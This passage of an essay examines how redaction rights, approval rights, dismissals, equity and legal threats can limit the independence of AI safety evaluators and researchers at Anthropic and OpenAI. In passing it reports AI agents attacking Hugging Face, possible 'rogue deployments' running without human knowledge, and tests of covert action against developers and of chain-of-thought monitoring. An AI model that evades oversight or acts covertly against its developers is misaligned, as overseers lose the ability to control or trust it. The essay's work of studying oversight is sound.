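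Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which could be especially useful because employees wrote many of them without expecting an evaluator to read them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

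Anthropic has been more open with METR, encouraging employees to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But employees can be encouraged to share information without knowing whether their conversations will stay private. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews.

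### Redaction and approval to publish

A right to approve a report gives a company more control than a right to redact it, because the company can block the whole report rather than only remove parts. The difference is smaller when most of the useful evidence is confidential. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which might make a formal veto unnecessary.

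In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions and printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

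Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. A trustworthy evaluator's summary is nearly as good as the original result when that result is clear, but readers have more reason to want ambiguous evidence itself, because another expert might reach a different conclusion. The redactions prevent outside experts from making their own assessment.

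Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what was driving the speedup could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worried about. The second reason is serious, and a company with nothing to hide could give it too. Outsiders can't tell whether it applies to every redaction, but another evaluator with access to the unredacted text could.

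Transluce's agreement with OpenAI partly limits the company's control over access and publication. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive a complete version of Transluce's findings and can hear disputes about access and redactions. The committee oversees OpenAI independently of the company's executives, but it is part of the Foundation, which controls the company.

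Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was premature to talk of "auditing" safety claims. Companies rarely make structured claims that an evaluator could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. On this view, evaluators should publish their evidence and not only their verdict. An accountant can write a short opinion because readers know which rules she applied, but METR has no comparable rules, so its readers have to trust its judgement more.

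Companies can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR did not consider whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out. In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) examined the company's redactions and thought its stated reasons justified them on balance.

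### The next invitation

METR has described how wanting to keep good relations with companies affects its work. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report about all four.

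The companies had no right to approve that public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. But it also lists several concessions.

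- Any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR explicitly noted this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It called this "a subjective judgment call".
- Some details that supported METR's main claims disappeared without any note.

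METR then explained that this was partly because its "work relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". Those relationships affected the design, including the option to leave silently, as well as smaller decisions. For example, METR set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.

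METR wrote, "We stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations." It considered the exercise an excellent step forward and wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

The admission makes METR more credible in one respect, because an evaluator that wanted only to look independent would have kept quiet. METR's assurance about the conclusions is weaker evidence. The auditors in the experiment by Moore and colleagues still favoured their clients even when they had a reason to be accurate, so an evaluator can be sincere without knowing how far a relationship has influenced it. METR's main conclusion wasn't flattering, though. It thought AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" that run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them highly robust.

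Leaving out a weak, unimportant claim is ordinary editing, but it becomes bias if METR would have kept an equally weak claim that pleased a company. Readers can't check for this because they never see what METR cut. Companies could also withdraw without the report disclosing it, so readers can't tell whether METR never asked the other developers, they refused, or they left halfway through.

METR and Redwood described a related pressure in their work on the Hugging Face attack. They edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report,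 according to The Indian Express.

An evaluator may soften a report even if it doesn't expect to return, because it wants developers to keep inviting evaluators. This can be reasonable, since the public would know less about the next incident if one harsh report ended all such investigations. But the same argument will apply to every later report, so an evaluator that accepts it may never write a blunt one.

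### The contracts of autumn 2026

In September, Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

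Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it was only following its standard practice of redacting confidential information, not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic set out its three tiers of access on 15 October, and OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. The table combines the terms that Reuters, thezvi, Transluce and The Indian Express report.

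| Arrangement | What the evaluator can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (includes SecureBio) | A narrow question, such as the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
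| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Internal systems, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Similar rights to the second tier; Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents or practices |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; employees' accounts need attestation or independent support |
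| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is only preliminarily agreed | Its findings, under OpenAI's standard practice: OpenAI redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose major redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected alignment tests and a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; six weeks from early December | A report that Transluce controls, subject to requested redactions, with no results about internal-only models |
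| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, although the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Neither company's terms are better in every row. METR has much wider access at Anthropic than any of the four assessors has at OpenAI. But SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, while the agreements with Apollo and Transluce don't give OpenAI a general right to approve what they publish.

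Even METR's access at Anthropic has limits. Reuters reports that it excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, while CNA says Anthropic can redact these three subjects. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison fits the desk and the laptop, but unlike Anthropic, a bank doesn't choose its inspectors or decide how much they may see.

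The tiers also create an incentive, because Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. SecureBio therefore knows that the company will decide on its promotion soon after reading its findings. Anthropic explained that new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate and to build a working relationship. Inexperienced reviewers do make mistakes, but Anthropic could guard against those by commenting on a draft and publishing a reply, without also having the power to stop publication.

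Transluce can examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, and it can report its findings to OpenAI and the board committee. It can't share them with the public, even though the July breach involved models in internal testing. This may be the most important restriction at OpenAI. Transluce will still report which further access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

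Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain the conditions and limits of its work. The paper calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. Readers who learn that OpenAI refused a request can take the refusal into account, whereas without this right they would see only a report with fewer findings.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

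Altman promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce wrote that its access under the November terms was not comparable to that. Von Arx asked people to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, wrote that he had seen outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope, even though Altman had already promised much more. He asked his colleagues why they were having those conversations, and "Nobody had a good answer", as thezvi quotes him.

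OpenAI defended its terms, saying that its protocols balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the protocols, which cover secure workspaces, disputes, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. The company also said that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

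Security is a real concern because a stolen model or training method could be worth a lot, and giving more people access creates more ways for it to leak. The lack of standards is a weaker defence, since Anthropic had none to follow either when it gave METR much wider access a month earlier. OpenAI may have good reasons to move more slowly, but it hadn't attached any such condition to its promise.

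The agreements may still meet the looser terms of the White House accord, which OpenAI cited in its announcement. thezvi found it plausible that they do, welcomed the choice of credible partners, and hoped the pilots would lead to something closer to the original promise. OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment in 2027, with broader access and lasting about eight weeks, which would be an early test of that hope.

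### METR's critical reviews

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, according to its list of updates, and at least three of them contained serious criticism. If access gave developers as much influence as the evidence above suggests, evaluators who criticise them should lose access, and METR's dealings with Anthropic don't fit that prediction.

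In May 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. Five months after the review, Anthropic gave METR wider access than it gave anyone else.

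METR also published two versions of that review, one covering Anthropic's report as METR first received it and the other covering the changes Anthropic planned to make. It recommended the first to readers. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed two drafts of another report and explained how its reviews differed. Publishing both versions is a useful protection, because a company could otherwise fix its report in response to criticism and leave readers with only the milder review.

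The next review, in October, tested the veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing. After Anthropic's feedback, the reviewers made minor wording changes and improved part of their methodology, but they altered none of their conclusions. An unused veto can still influence what reviewers write, but this one evidently didn't stop them from criticizing Anthropic's report.

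In November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it also said that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research, and that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

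Publishing that so close to a share sale may be weaker evidence of independence than it looks. METR also found that Anthropic was improving its models at some tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This finding embarrassed Anthropic over its risk report, but it also suggested that the company's technology was advancing quickly, which may have pleased investors. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

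In all these three reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low at the time, and it may well have been. METR's criticism was therefore about Anthropic's reasoning and evidence. A company can tolerate such criticism more easily than a finding that it should stop work on a model. How Anthropic would respond to a finding like that is still unknown.

METR is also in a stronger position than most evaluators. It is well funded and well known, and Anthropic would attract attention if it dropped METR after a critical review. A small group in the first tier could lose its access with much less publicity, so METR's freedom to criticise isn't good evidence that SecureBio has the same freedom.

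OpenAI kept working with METR after the Hugging Face investigation. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and published an account in October, and METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI chose in November. However, OpenAI offered METR narrower work than METR had proposed. That offer is consistent with wanting to limit the damage from another critical report, but also with being worried mainly about leaks.

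## Dismissal, equity and job prospects as pressure on safety researchers

An organisation such as METR can survive losing one developer's goodwill because it can study other developers and its donors may keep funding it. A researcher on a company's own safety team depends on that one company for her salary and for permission to publish. Much of her wealth may also be in its shares, and her next employer will probably ask the company about her.

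### What a researcher stands to lose

Suppose a researcher concludes, a week before a planned release, that a model's safeguards don't work. She holds $4 million in company shares and forfeits half of them if she leaves within two years. If she thinks pressing the point carries a 5% risk of dismissal, speaking up has an expected cost of $100,000 in shares alone. Dismissal would also weaken her finding, because she would lose access to the test results that could show she was right. Employers in California can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so it is hard to prove afterwards why someone was dismissed.

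Her shares put pressure on her even when nobody threatens her. If her finding delays the release and the company's value falls by 5%, she loses $200,000, even if the company keeps a promise never to retaliate. While the company is private, she can usually sell her shares only when it allows her to, so she has a reason to stay on good terms with it even after she leaves.

A non-disparagement clause forbids a former employee to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret. A confidentiality agreement would stop her from publishing test results, but a non-disparagement clause would also stop her from saying that she thinks the company is careless. Because she may still praise the company, the public hears former employees' compliments but not their complaints. If the clause also forbids her to mention that it exists, the public doesn't know that complaints are being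 withheld.

Control over papers is harder to see. A manager can refuse a paper, ask for another round of changes, or hold it until the model it describes is out of date. Any of these can be justified, since papers sometimes contain trade secrets or weak analysis. But a researcher who has seen two papers stall may choose a topic less likely to be blocked for the third, so no one has a rejected paper to complain about.

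A company can also hinder researchers without dismissing them, by withholding resources from their work. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team on the risks of very powerful future models, resigned in May 2024. He said OpenAI had left the team short of resources and broken its public promise to give it computing power, according to *openai exodus*.

Employees may expect punishment even if no one has threatened it. In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly questioned the company's subpoenas to its critics. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes his opening words, "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career". His criticism was that "this doesn't seem great". If a senior employee thought such mild criticism might put his career at risk, junior staff with harsher opinions could reasonably keep quiet.

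### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that had no end date and forbade them to reveal that it existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that people who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticised the company, could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

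The employees had already earned the equity, so the proposal to take it away was a threat by almost any baseline philosophers use. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that gave the company this power and bore his signature. The provision could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never used it.

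OpenAI dropped the terms once they became public. It said that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees that May and updated its documents, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). In July, whistleblowers said they had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley's office asked OpenAI twice that month for its past and current agreements and hadn't received them by the start of August. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency.

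In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024), Kokotajlo said that several of the OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

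Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. Readers were right to want more details, but the signatories' main complaint was that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving them. Their vagueness is therefore weak evidence of whether they had anything serious to disclose.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

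OpenAI had dismissed two researchers for alleged leaks that April. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo) named them as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on Leike's team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on safety before moving to reasoning research. It wasn't clear what either had supposedly leaked.

Two months later, Aschenbrenner said that the document was a harmless piece of brainstorming he had shared with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He believed he was really fired for taking concerns about OpenAI's security to its board. OpenAI denied that these concerns had led to his dismissal.

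An outsider can't easily tell which of the two accounts is right. Sharing an internal document outside the company can break a rule even if the document is harmless, and an employer looking for a reason to dismiss a critic could use such a breach. By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI did at least tell him which act it fired him for. According to the newsletter thezvi, giving him that reason made OpenAI look worse, and the experience may have influenced how little the company said about its next dismissals of safety researchers.

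### Economic research that OpenAI held back

In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses, while continuing to publish favourable findings. At least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

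OpenAI said the team did rigorous work and that it had widened the team's scope since hiring its first chief economist. In an internal memo, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the company should talk about hard subjects but should also take responsibility for solving the problems, because it puts AI into the world.

Kwon's position is reasonable for a company deciding what to build but a poor rule for deciding what to publish, because a finding that AI will eliminate certain jobs may be true years before anyone has a solution. If OpenAI did hold back such findings, readers would get too optimistic a picture even if everything it published were accurate, just as investors do when a seller shows them only the best of several honest ratings. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the unpublished work, so it's hard to say how much there was or whether some of it wasn't good enough to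 publish.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, two of whom had helped investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR in that investigation, Mikita Balesni also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

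All three were prominent critics of the industry's direction. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes down before answering. They wanted companies to avoid designs that would hide this reasoning. Wang had coined "pacing" for slowing development so that safety research can catch up.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of events. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal for companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Balesni says that after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal, he shared it, without company secrets, with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then chief scientist at Redwood Research. METR had also contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. Korbak messaged him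 about that work on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the encrypted app Signal.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

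Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. They say they were given different reasons for their dismissal. The table draws on the Hindustan Times story, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, and posts and letter passages that Indian Express (2026) and Financial Express printed.

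| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of "unsanctioned channels" with a third party | Talking to METR was his job; he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked secrets | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed |
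| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

Korbak says OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. On 8 October, the three researchers published a four-page letter to board members and OpenAI's safety committees. They denied being the source for The Information's article and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers keep talking to outside experts.

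OpenAI has consistently given a different explanation. It first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A research executive wrote to staff on 7 October that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Two days later, the company said publicly that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter". It also said that it agreed with the letter about outside evaluators and monitoring and had supported the three in speaking up.

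OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, though this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She said the company had no problem with Wang having access to the inbox, which leaves open whether it objected to something Wang did with that access.

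### What is still unknown about the cause

None of these accounts identifies the information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, or who received it. OpenAI hasn't said publicly that any of them was The Information's source, what the further breach was, or whether it told the researchers about that breach. thezvi points out that a company with good reasons for a dismissal can still have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to publish them.

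Some of the evidence fits either side's account. Disappearing messages look like destroyed evidence to someone investigating a leak, but Korbak considered them a basic security practice, and people with nothing to hide use them too. The timing is also ambiguous. The three had recently pressed for things that could slow OpenAI down or expose it, but OpenAI also had a recent leak to investigate, and people who work closely with outsiders are obvious people to question.

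OpenAI's previous tolerance of criticism counts somewhat in its favour. According to the researchers' own letter, nearly 400 of its employees signed the July petition for an industry-wide slowdown. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and was glad he was allowed to say so. If OpenAI routinely dismissed people for criticism, he might have gone sooner. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues troubles a company much less than helping an outside investigator or campaigning against a particular design.

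The researchers have the stronger case on procedure. An employer confident of its position could have told each of them privately, in writing, which rule they broke, and they say OpenAI did not. OpenAI also said it was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and Wang's account, if true, describes such a mistake.

The dismissals may have had more than one cause. An employee can break a rule and lose her job over it only because her managers were already tired of her. The best evidence on that would be how OpenAI treated other people who had done the same things, including whether any of the others the investigators questioned had used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs. Balesni later wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation", with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety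 researchers over Signal chats*.

### How the dismissals affect colleagues

A dismissal can frighten colleagues whether or not it was justified. They see that three people who dealt with outside safety groups, or argued for slowing down, lost their jobs on the same day. They don't know what the three did wrong, so they can't be sure they aren't doing the same thing.

Vague reasons make this worse. If an engineer knows that one of ten ways of dealing with an evaluator could get her fired, but not which one, she may avoid all ten. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organisations so that nobody "has to guess where the shifting lines now are", and thezvi called those rules a key early test. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo does draw a line, but it doesn't help an engineer who has seen something worrying and lacks the company's approval to talk.

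Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is well placed to hear this, but he is also a party to the dispute, and people who had become afraid were more likely to contact him than people who hadn't. thezvi noticed that current employees had not commented. Their silence could be due to fear, loyalty, legal advice or agreement with the decision.

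METR also declined to comment on the dismissals, although its own contact was one of the people OpenAI had dismissed. It may have thought it shouldn't take sides in an employment dispute, but an evaluator hoping for access to a company also has a reason to say nothing.

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but OpenAI chose METR as one of its assessors in November. Wang later worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". An evaluator with office access and all the documents it requested can still miss a problem that a nervous employee would once have mentioned informally.

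### California's claims about OpenAI's culture

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture "that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tests models and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a community. No court had ruled on either claim, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

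Those claims are about testing and public statements, so the state could win without showing why Korbak, Balesni and Wang lost their jobs. A culture that puts growth first would make retaliation more plausible, but Bonta's description of the culture is itself an allegation.

According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiries by answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. It also says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found.

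The lawsuit may matter more for what it uncovers. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Two of the dismissed researchers investigated the attack at the centre of the case, so their messages could be part of that evidence. A settlement before trial could keep much of the evidence private.

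### How common such pressure is in other jobs

A few disputes at one company can't show how often employers pressure the people who check their work. Internal auditors, who examine their own company's finances and practices, are in a position much like that of a company's safety staff. Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). Of these, 55% said someone had directed them at least once to suppress or significantly change a valid finding, and 49% said someone had told them to stay away from a high-risk area.

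Internal auditors usually have professional standards and can report directly to a committee of the board, but more than half still received such an order. Under the White House accord, a board committee will also receive reports on each AI company's monitoring. The survey suggests that this arrangement alone won't stop managers from trying to change what the committee reads.

The 55% counts people who had ever received such an order, so the share of findings that companies tamper with could be far lower than half. If only one report in 250 attracted an order, an auditor who wrote 20 reports a year for ten years would have a 55% chance of receiving at least one. Some auditors will also have refused.

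Boeing is a closer comparison to AI testing, because the US Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf that aircraft meet the rules. Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, during the 737 MAX's certification. Of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A US House committee published the results in its 2020 report on the aircraft, after two crashes had killed 346 people.

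The survey directly measures the fear that Korbak describes at second hand, though the 29% figure may be too low because Boeing was asking its own employees whether they feared the company. It doesn't show that pressure on these employees caused the crashes, or that any of them approved something they thought unsafe. Unlike most AI safety researchers, they also had a formal duty to the regulator. An anonymous survey run by someone outside the AI companies would be an inexpensive way to find out whether AI safety researchers are more or less afraid than Boeing's employees were.

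### Evaluators who may join the company

Some outside evaluators would like to work for the company they review. In METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman (2026) drew attention to this in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, citing METR's disclosures.

METR had followed the AEF-1 standard, which includes a question about whether any evaluation staff simultaneously work for the company or its direct competitors. METR truthfully answered no. Bak-Coleman points out that the question doesn't cover someone who has just left a company or hopes to join one.

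The hope of a job can influence an evaluator even if the company does nothing to encourage it. She may soften a finding because she expects future colleagues to read it, or because she has started to imagine herself on their side. The same hope could also make her more thorough, since a company that wants good safety researchers should prefer one who finds real problems.

Studies of credit-rating analysts, who often take jobs at the firms they rate, have found evidence that job prospects can make evaluators more careful or less reliable. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found that analysts inflated their ratings of firms they were about to join, but not of other firms. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire the more accurate analysts. Wanting a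 career in the industry may therefore make an evaluator more careful in general, while wanting a job at one particular company, as the METR evaluator did, may make her less reliable about that company.

Nobody has shown that the talks changed METR's assessment. Even the direction of any influence is hard to guess, since the main finding could both embarrass Anthropic and please its investors.

People also move from AI companies to outside evaluators. Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI with a complaint about its research, joined METR and contributed to its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among others. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and is listed as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model. Former insiders know where to look for problems, but they could be too kind to old colleagues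 or too harsh on an employer they left unhappily, and either concern could apply to Cunningham.

Defenders of these arrangements can argue, in line with Bloomfield's point about expertise, that a small field can't avoid such ties. Excluding everyone with a past connection would leave evaluators who are easier to fool.

That argument works well for past jobs, which nobody can undo, but less well for job talks during an assessment. The evaluator could have postponed the talks until the report was out, or METR could have moved that person to other work. Postponing would have risked losing the offer, and a reassignment would have been hard for METR, which already struggles to hire enough researchers. Cooling-off rules would make someone accept such drawbacks in advance, and the company could take on some of the burden by holding the offer open.

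## Legal and political threats against outside researchers

Academics who have never worked for an AI company and take no money from one have no contract or shares to lose. Most journalists and campaign groups are in the same position. But all of them usually have to accept a company's terms to use and study its product, and the company can sue them.

### How an unused threat can stop a study

Suppose a university researcher wants to test whether a chatbot's safeguards hold against persistent users. She opens an account and accepts terms of service that forbid attempts to bypass the safeguards. Her experiment consists of such attempts, so she breaks the contract with her first prompt.

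If the company notices, it can suspend the researcher's account. She then can't repeat a test that a reviewer questions, and any of her other projects that use the same model have to stop too.

An outside researcher may also face a claim under computer-misuse law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access, and it allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. A company could argue that breaking its terms ended the researcher's authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so this argument may well fail, but the researcher would need a lawyer to assess the risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, raises similar questions about prompts that defeat a safeguard.

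A researcher might think there is a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $500,000 to defend (both figures are invented), which makes the expected cost $5,000. If a letter from the company's lawyers raises her estimate to 10%, the expected cost rises to $50,000, and the company has paid only for the letter. A small nonprofit may worry more about the worst case than the expected cost, because a single lawsuit could close it even if it won.

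A much smaller threat may be enough to deter a university researcher than to make a hired evaluator sign a false endorsement. The evaluator risks exposure, while the researcher can give in by choosing another topic, which leaves no false statement for anyone to discover.

### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

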